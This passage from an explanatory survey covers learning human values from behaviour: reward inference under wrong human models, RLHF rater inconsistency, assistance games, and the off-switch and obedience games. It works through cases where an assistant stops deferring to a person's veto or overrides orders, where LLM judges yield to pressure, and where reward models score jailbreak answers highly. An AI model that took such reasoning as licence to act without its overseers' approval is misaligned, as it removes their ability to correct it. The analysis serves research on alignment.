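Potential-based shaping causes this problem. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.95. For any potential h, the analyst can add 0.95h(s′) − h(s) to every reward without changing the model's predictions. At Ana's real discount factor, these additions cancel only partly, leaving an extra reward of (0.95 − 0.9)h(s′) whenever she reaches state s′. If h is −100 for being tired and 0 for being rested, every evening that leaves her tired carries a penalty of 5. In the earlier example,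 Ana's reward for watching was 2 when she was rested and 1 when she was tired, and her best plan was to watch every evening. With the penalty, her best plan is to go to bed every evening, even though the reward function fits her behaviour perfectly under the analyst's assumption.

The discount factor was only slightly wrong, but the potential was enormous. An analyst who fixes the reward for going to bed at zero in both states rules out such potentials, and would infer from the same record that watching is worth about 2.04 when Ana is rested and 1.04 when she is tired, very close to the truth. Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns only exact agreement, and they expect a nearly correct discount factor to give similar policies. They also note that the problem can disappear if the analyst knows more about the reward. For example, if only one transition has any reward, the discount factor no longer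 affects which policies are best.

Being wrong about consequences can matter more. An analyst who thought that watching never left Ana tired would infer that watching is worth only 1.37 when she is rested and 0.37 when she is tired. If she then took the job with a late start, the analyst would predict that she watches on 80% of rested evenings, but she would watch on 88%.

Hong and colleagues prove that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to either kind of error. For discounting, their limit is

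2 × |A| × R × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and γ and γ′ are the assumed and actual discount factors. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.95 and 0.9, this comes to 40. The divergence for Ana's slightly careless model was 0.021, so the formula is no help in judging whether a particular error is acceptable. It does prove that the divergence shrinks to nothing as the discount factor approaches the right one.

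### How a bias can help

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that people with biases can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational people, provided the observer has the right model of the bias. They used simulated people because nobody can assign biases to real ones or look up their true reward functions. The simulated people were noisy, short-sighted, too optimistic, too confident of controlling events, or biased in other ways that the researchers could write as changes to the standard equation for planning.

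In 20 randomly generated environments, the researchers calculated how much probability an ideal observer would give to the true reward function after watching each person. For every type of bias except a distorted response to gains and losses, the observer learned more from the biased person than from a rational one in at least one setting of the bias.

In a driving simulation, a driver who plans well merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so an observer can't infer that preference from the merge. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed tries to overtake by leaving the road, while one who doesn't care merges. With four possible reward functions, an observer who became certain of the right one would gain 1.39 units of information. The observer gained 0.70 from a driver who looked three steps ahead, 0.56 from one who looked five steps ahead, and 0.004 from one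 who looked seven.

Ana's 20 early nights similarly help show how strongly she prefers one option, as long as the analyst has the right formula for them. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but they didn't test this on anyone.

The observer did much worse with the wrong model. When it assumed noisy rationality but people had systematic biases, it could end up giving the truth less probability than it had before seeing any behaviour. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a better one was beyond their planning horizon. The observer took this as evidence that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one, or better. Using the wrong model hurt the observer's performance much more than changing from one correctly modelled bias to another.

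Ignoring biases did much less harm in Shah and colleagues' experiment than in Chan and colleagues', but Shah and colleagues measured only how well a planner did with the inferred rewards. Chan and colleagues' main score heavily penalises an observer for being confident and wrong, even if the mistake would not have changed the plan.

In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even modelling the wrong form of short-sightedness was better than modelling none. A designer who suspects that Ana neglects the future might therefore gain from modelling that bias roughly. But the observer's model was wrong only in its details, and the designer would first have to be right that Ana is biased.

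### Learners and imperfect demonstrators

Some errors in a human model are temporary. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who starts with mistaken estimates of what is good for them, but whose behaviour gradually settles into noisy rationality. An observer can count how often the person has taken each action and convert the frequencies into rewards with the usual formula. If the person's own errors shrink at a suitable rate, the observer's average error roughly halves each time the number of choices quadruples. Error from a lasting bias would not shrink in this way, and neither would error from a wrong value of β, which the observer must know from the start.

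Another approach limits how much reward people lose through their mistakes, without describing the mistakes themselves. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a maximum regret, ε, and discard every reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour loses more than ε. With several demonstrators, they keep only the reward functions that satisfy all the limits, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

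For Ana, suppose ε is 0.2 per evening. If watching is better by g, she loses an average of 0.2g per evening by sometimes going to bed early, so g can be at most 1. If bed is better by g, she loses an average of 0.8g by staying up late, so g can be at most 0.25. The gap in favour of watching is therefore between −0.25 and 1. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on a formula for her mistakes.

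Several people together can reveal more about their preferences than one person can, even if none of them is close to perfect. Kim and colleagues built a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts and simulated demonstrators who each knew only one. Under the inferred reward function, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best score by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever most demonstrators do. They also trained a language model on five demonstrators who could each use one arithmetic tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, it scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than chance.

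Choosing ε is difficult. The method rules out the true reward function if ε is too small, and almost any reward function fits if it's too large. Kim and colleagues suggest treating an unknown ε as a setting to tune, but we can't tell from Ana's record how much her late nights harm her. The normative assumption is now a single number instead of a theory of mistakes, which at least makes it easier to discuss.

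*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies experts who differ only slightly from the model. Its method chooses the environments in which to watch an expert, so that the inferred reward will also work in other environments. If the expert is modelled correctly, the loss in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. If the model is wrong, for instance by assuming the wrong amount of noise, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This is another optimistic result, since a slightly imperfect expert adds only a slight error.

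### Optimising a nearly correct objective

A small error in the inferred values may do little harm until a machine acts on them. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when a machine whose values have passed a strict test keeps getting better at pursuing them.

In their simplest example, a machine controls two railway switches. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The machine assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1. Suppose all four outcomes start equally likely, and the machine then makes the probability of each proportional to exp(k × the machine's value for it), where k measures the machine's power to optimise. This is the formula for noisy rationality with k in place of β. The expected value to people changes with k as follows:

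| Optimising power k | Machine with people's values | Machine that is wrong about the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The mistaken machine does almost no harm at low power but causes a crash nearly every time at high power. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, some machine of this kind will pass any test that allows a mistake about even one outcome. If people consider some outcomes perfect, such a machine has to be wrong about all of those and at least one more.

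When there are continuously many outcomes, no test of this kind is strict enough. The test can require the machine's values to be within any chosen distance of people's values almost everywhere, but the machine's values could still have a narrow, high spike at the worst possible outcome, which a powerful enough machine will find.

Inaccurate values need not do much harm if every error is small. If the machine's value for every outcome were within δ of the true one, the outcome it scored highest could be at most 2δ worse than the best, however powerful the machine was. The railway machine is right about three outcomes out of four but as wrong as possible about the fourth. Learned values are most likely to have such large errors where there is little data, and people collect few demonstrations of train crashes. New surroundings can also make a small error more harmful. This is why Hong and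 colleagues limit the error in the reward function but give no limit on the harm from acting on it.

A machine's objective can also include all the right things but give them the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues imagine a machine that runs a restaurant and aims both to serve many meals and to satisfy its customers. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may serve as many as its budget allows and abandon satisfaction completely. This can happen if the restaurant can achieve a combination of the two that people would hate but where neither can be increased without reducing the other.

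These theorems prove that disastrous machines can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues expect most natural value functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They considered estimating how likely a disastrous machine is by assuming that training tends to produce simple functions, but the estimate would depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann also faced. As a remedy, Cross and colleagues prefer building machines that optimise less hard, such as quantilisers.

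### Why the theorems disagree

The pessimistic theorems concern the worst case. Hong and colleagues' first theorem allows a quirk to fall exactly where the data are, and Cross and colleagues allow an error to fall exactly where a machine will look for the best outcome. The second possibility is more worrying, because optimisation steers a machine towards outcomes that its values overrate, whereas nothing steers a person's quirks towards an analyst's data. The errors about a person's options that Freedman and colleagues studied followed a similar pattern, in that they were usually harmless but occasionally very damaging.

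The optimistic theorems assume that some of the hardest work is already done. Hong and colleagues assume that the right human model would identify the reward. Skalse and Abate instead allow the usual ambiguity about the reward, so a small error in discounting could leave room for an enormous potential function. The theorem from Kim and colleagues requires a limit on regret, which someone has to supply.

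A human model can fit behaviour perfectly and still have a large error in Hong and colleagues' sense, because they measure error by comparing the person's behaviour with what the model predicts under the person's true reward function. Suppose Ana gives tomorrow half its proper weight, and going to bed is really better for her by 0.22. Given that value, noisy rationality with β = 1 predicts that she watches on 45% of evenings. She actually watches on 80%, so the divergence is 0.26, more than 12 times as large as in the first example. The divergence would be 0.83 if she wanted the opposite of everything she seemed to want. Yet an analyst can fit the same model to her record by inferring that watching is better for her by 1.39, and the model's forecasts will then be exactly right.

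So the bound doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It guarantees good values if the designer's human model is nearly right, but the designer can't tell from Ana's record alone whether it is. Neglect of tomorrow is a common and fairly mild bias, yet it is already large enough that the bound guarantees little. The bound is more useful after someone has identified the main biases, when the remaining errors are small, such as a slightly wrong β or a minor mistake about how steeply Ana discounts the future.

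## How do these problems appear in training on human feedback?

Developers choose a human model whenever they train a chatbot on people's comparisons, even if they don't call it that. With the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the meta-rule is the one we applied to Ana's evenings, except that the record mixes many people's choices. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe the usual assumption behind this approach, which is that people have a fixed probability of preferring one answer to another, and each rater's click is a noisy sample of that stable preference. With enough clicks, the noise should average out.

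For training on human feedback to work, raters must have a preference between the two answers, still hold it a week later and report it accurately. They must also judge by roughly the same standard, and their preferences must fit on a single scale. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people's preferences are sometimes circular. No set of scores can reproduce the choices of a rater who prefers answer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is friendlier, and C to A because it is shorter.

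### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that something similar happens in RLHF. They searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, for cases where someone had scored exactly the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 44 cases and sorted them into four kinds.

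| Kind of response | What the rater does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Gives a score without having a view | An exchange of greetings scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the task or the answer | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
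| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, which may not be fully settled | A chatbot's agreement with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The table doesn't show how common each kind is among ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases where the scores had changed, so they were bound to find few settled preferences. They also had to judge for themselves whether an exchange gave anyone a reason to have a view.

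The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The first wording scored about 15 points higher on average, so the difference wasn't only random noise, and collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it.

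When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority's judgment of whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. They also report that filtering raises the average harm score by 13.2 points. But in their detailed results, 13.2 is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

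Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings too lenient. The ratings could also affect consistency, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not which set of verdicts is right. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. A developer who does so is assuming that consistent people are better judges of harm.

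Raters' working conditions may cause some inconsistency. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long periods of stressful work could change what raters prefer, and they propose ways to look for this effect but haven't measured it. Suppose 70% of rested raters prefer one answer, but only 40% of distressed raters do. If half the clicks come from distressed raters, the reward model learns a 55% preference for that answer, and more clicks only make that estimate more precise.

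### Raters who don't notice a swap

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to explain their choice, but on four of these pages Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants did not point out 91% of the 200 swaps. One person, who had chosen an answer about how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

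The participants' explanations make this result look less alarming. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped answer, while 34.5% drew on the answer the person had actually chosen, so these people apparently remembered their reasons even though they didn't object to the swap. Most of the rest were too vague to trace to either answer. Missing a swap also doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary, and ordinary annotation involves no swaps. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of comparisons, compared with about 50% by chance, which is a more direct reason for concern.

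Some developers use language models instead of people to judge answers. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. Some models seemed to catch the error only by rereading their own explanations. When Wu had the models state a choice without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three others also became significantly worse, while six still caught nearly every error.

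Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu described the models' choices correctly but said the other answer was much better and urged them to reconsider. The median model then switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time. The models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind today's best, so current rates may differ. A developer who replaces raters with a language model still has to find out what its choices depend on.

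### How much do wrong labels matter?

Wu also trained reward models on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons after swapping the winner and the loser in some of them. Wu measured the strength of the learned signal as the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this gap for a small model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for a larger one. The small model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

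The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain the difference. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer one answer, which gives a gap of 1.39. If we swap 30% of the labels at random, that answer's share of the votes becomes

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

and the gap falls to ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49. The better answer is still ahead, and accuracy measures only which answer is ahead. With enough data, random errors in fewer than half of the labels shrink every gap but reverse none of them.

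Non-random errors can do more harm than random ones. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is worrying because raters are probably least reliable when two answers are close.

A reward model can also look successful when it has learned nothing useful. When half of the labels are swapped, the data contain no information about which answers people prefer, but the reward model trained on them still tended to give longer answers higher scores. Wu used it to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each question. The chosen answers were no better than random ones, although the reward model's scores rose as it had more answers to choose from.

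### Raters with different standards

Even perfectly consistent raters can give a reward model misleading data if they judge by different standards. One person may call an answer helpful because it is informative, and another because it is comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking them again won't reveal this, because both will give the same ratings as before. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

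The main example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to university. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of government aid for low-income students. The other 20% need the grant to afford university. From this 80–20 split, the reward model learns to score leaving out the grant 1.39 higher than mentioning it. The formula gives the same figure for these students, who are all certain but disagree with one another, as it did for Ana, who was one person choosing differently on different nights.

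The reward model also doesn't account for how much each student has at stake. If leaving out the grant is worth 1 to each well-off student and including it is worth 20 to each poorer student, then including it is better by an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 per student.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to each answer in the set, with a comparison against itself counting as a half. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

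Suppose 100 raters compare a brief answer, a thorough one and a rambling one. Sixty want brevity, so they rank the brief answer first, the thorough one second and the rambling one last. The other 40 want detail, so they rank the thorough answer first, the rambling one second and the brief one last.

| Answer | Preferred to brief | Preferred to thorough | Preferred to rambling | Borda count | Fitted score |
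|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 0 |
| Thorough | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 | −1.24 |

The thorough answer gets the highest score, and the fitted scores predict that 58% of raters would choose it over the brief answer, when only 40% do. If the developers had left out the rambling answer, which nobody ranks first, the brief answer would have won. The winner therefore depends on which answers the developers compare.

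It also gives raters a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60 people who want brevity pretended to prefer the rambling answer to the thorough one, the thorough answer's Borda count would fall to 0.43 and the brief answer would win.

Borda count can be a reasonable way to combine people's preferences. It gives little weight to very strong preferences, which hurts the low-income students but could also stop a few people with extreme views from deciding the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks answers by their average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer. In general, though, no method can recover average values from comparisons alone, because they show which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

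Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of hidden context in the public dataset that Wu later used. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and for the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves had no input showing which instruction applied. They tested it on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. This model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons.

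To fix this, they trained a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. The range is wide where raters' standards conflict. If a developer cautiously judges each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, helpful but harmful answers score low. In the better of two versions, this rule reduced how often the model scored the harmful answer higher from 25.1% with the standard method to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the rule, the same reward model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time. The improvement therefore depended on the developers' own decision to be cautious when standards conflict.

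### A separate β for each choice

Another approach is to trust some raters more than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) weights each rater's judgements using an estimated reliability score. The scores averaged 0.65 in one public dataset and 0.62 in another, on a scale where 0.5 would mean guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models of noise can capture many inconsistencies, but they think different causes of inconsistency need different remedies. For example, a developer might discard a score from someone who has no view, but ask a clearer question if someone's view depends on the wording.

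*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) adjusts β for each choice. One of the biases it covers appears in a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If most raters make this mistake, a reward model will learn it. Changing β for all the choices at once doesn't help, because that only rescales the scores.

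Horter and colleagues ask a language model for the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a bias, then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.8 gets a β of about 0.05, and one with D = 0.2 gets about 0.95. When training begins with equal scores, each choice affects them in proportion to its β. One sound choice therefore outweighs three biased ones, whose combined weight is about 0.15.

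They tested the method on simulated raters who picked the biased answer three times out of four. On problems covering 29 biases, a language model trained with the adjustable β gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. A model trained with a fixed β was right only about 1.7% of the time, whichever value they used.

The results depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, the adjustable β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed one. For four biases it could barely recognise, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to pick the wrong answer. They could do this because the problems had known right answers, but nobody could label Ana's late nights that way.

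They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism, and respond that they let it do so only for errors psychologists have long studied. This limit is sensible, much like discounting the choice of a tourist who looks the wrong way before crossing the road, but it leaves out most disagreements about what makes a good answer.

### Do raters judge rewards or decisions?

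Raters sometimes compare short clips of a robot or a simulated vehicle instead of written answers. The standard rule assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. If the reward is −5 for a scrape and −50 for a crash, the first clip totals 0 and the second −5. The standard rule therefore predicts that over 99% of raters will prefer the clip of the car heading for the wall.

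Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge regret instead. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward the car could still earn from a given position. The first car starts in safety and ends just before an unavoidable crash, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The second starts where a scrape is the best it can hope for, and ends in safety, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. On this model, raters prefer the second clip, as nearly everyone would.

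The choice between these models also affects what we can learn from the data. Suppose a machine loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If we add 2 to every reward, it gains 1 point per step instead and does best by never reaching the goal. Under the standard rule, raters comparing clips of equal length would make the same choices with either reward function, but raters who judge regret would not. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, provided the analyst knows that raters judge regret.

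In their experiment, 50 people learned to steer a delivery van around a grid and then made 1,812 comparisons. The regret model predicted their choices better, with an average error of 0.57, against 0.62 for the standard rule and 0.69 for guessing. With many comparisons, both models led to nearly perfect driving, but with fewer comparisons, the regret model did so more often.

The regret model assumes that raters recognise good behaviour when they see it and prefer a sound decision to a lucky one. Such raters would disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even when it wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

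*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers raters who judge behaviour by its regret while the developer assumes they judge it by its total reward. The reward model then learns how far each action falls short of the best one. This equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with each state's value as the potential, so relying on it can lead to bad advice when circumstances change, as with Ana's late-start job.

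Each of these repairs replaces one model of human behaviour with another. Raheja and Pochhi describe several more, including a training method based on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

### Comparisons with a clear winner

One defence of the standard rule is that many comparisons don't need a sophisticated human model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the rule works reasonably well when raters share a standard, have stable views and can express them through the task. They think many RLHF comparisons meet these conditions, particularly when one answer is clearly better. In PluriHarms, 89% of raters gave two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives scores within 15 points of each other. If the remaining errors are random, the answers can still be ranked correctly from a large dataset.

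A small retest gives this defence some support. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers chose answers that differed in how they used personal information, which may be harder to judge than factual accuracy. They trained and tested their reward model on strong preferences only, and it predicted 72.8% of them, about as often as people repeated their own strong preferences.

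Developers can't solve the problem by keeping only the clear comparisons, because they also want chatbots to handle politics, emotional distress and requests that might be dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people's views to be least settled on these subjects. Repeating some comparisons would be a fairly cheap way to find which views are stable, but a stable preference can still be a bad guide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and someone who likes flattery may like it just as much three days later. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users.

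## Can uncertainty or deference replace the choice?

Some researchers would rather not fix the human model in advance. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to watch them, ask them questions and let them stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind this approach: the machine's only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, it starts out uncertain what those are, and its ultimate source of information about them is people's behaviour. The last principle already requires a meta-rule, but a rough one might be enough if people could correct the machine as it went along.

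### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made this idea precise with what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the human acts. Because the reward is the human's, a robot that sees someone craving coffee every morning learns to make coffee for that person, not to seek coffee for itself.

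The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items of stationery, and then a robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, while the robot can make 90 of either or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If the person ignores the robot, two paperclips are the best choice, since they are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that considered every θ equally likely would then learn only that θ is above 0.5, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot will conclude that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

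Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, which is a poor assumption when they are trying to teach. But the robot now has to know whether the person is teaching. If someone with θ = 0.9 made one of each out of habit, the robot would produce goods worth 50 when it could have produced goods worth 81.

Assistance games are also hard to solve, because the robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which develops a method for larger games, notes that earlier studies mostly used tiny grid worlds, about ten possible goals or fewer, and unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods whose average performance approaches at least 63% of the best possible over many interactions. This guarantee assumes that the assistant and the human each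 follow a specified learning algorithm, and people may not behave that way.

### The off switch

The best-known argument for uncertainty concerns whether a machine will let people turn it off. Suppose Ana's assistant is thinking of moving her early meeting to the afternoon so that she can sleep. It gives a probability of 0.6 to this being worth 10 to her and 0.4 to its being worth −10, perhaps because her boss would be annoyed. Leaving the meeting alone is worth 0. If the assistant goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

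0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the assistant proposes the change and Ana always knows what is best for her, she will approve the change when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Because the assistant's objective is what is best for Ana, it has a reason to keep her veto working.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that, whatever the robot believes, deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. The robot benefits only because the person's choice depends on how good the action is, so it would gain nothing from a switch pressed at random.

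Ana sometimes makes mistakes, though. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, she will veto some good changes and approve some bad ones, and deferring to her is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. More generally, if the assistant gives a change a probability p of being good, and p is above 50%, deferring is better only when e is below 1 − p, the assistant's own chance of being wrong. So it should defer only if it thinks Ana is less likely to be wrong than it is.

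| Probability that the change is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if Ana's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The assumed error rate, e, is part of the human model. Under noisy rationality, e equals 1/(1 + exp(10β)) in this example. An assistant that assumes β = 0.05 expects Ana to be wrong 38% of the time and asks her, while one that assumes β = 0.03 expects her to be wrong 43% of the time and moves the meeting without asking. Deferring to Ana was meant to avoid deciding when she is mistaken, but measuring e requires deciding that about her past answers.

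Sometimes a machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. Their calculations for imperfect people assume that the person is noisily rational and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. A designer would still have to specify the pattern of error.

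Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine so uncertain that it nearly always asks makes it less useful, though it may seem safer. The robot in their simulations produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. A very uncertain assistant might not know which changes to suggest to Ana.

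### How little error it takes

In the example of Ana's meeting, the assistant would tolerate many mistakes before it stopped asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes a case where it would tolerate almost none. An assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

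0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

So Rob stops asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. Rob gains little by asking here because Alice would probably like the hotel and wouldn't mind it much if she didn't. Rob could easily mishear her that often, and Neth points out that people also lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. A designer could try to make Rob ignore these possibilities, but Rob would then understand people badly and do worse at other tasks.

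Neth also questions whether a machine will always accept free information. The theorem assumes that the machine maximises expected value, but a designer might prefer one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such a machine can rationally refuse free information because the information might be misleading. A machine can also rationally refuse if it suspects it will update its beliefs incorrectly, and perfect updating is too hard to compute in general. These arguments show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often it would fail.

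### Obedience and a wrong model

If a machine may sometimes overrule people, it matters how well it chooses when to do so. A car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, for example, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. They proved that if the robot's models are right, inferring preferences from the orders works at least as well as always obeying, and works better if the person sometimes gives bad orders, though the robot has to disobey sometimes to gain that advantage.

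Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots incorrect lists of what people care about. A robot with extra, irrelevant items obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot with items missing obeyed too little, and could do worse than if it had followed every order. For example, an assistant whose list includes Ana's enjoyment and sleep, but not her promise to finish the series with her sister, could treat an order that keeps the promise as a mistake. The researchers conclude that designers should give robots too many possible reasons for an order rather than too few, and for now err on the side of obedience.

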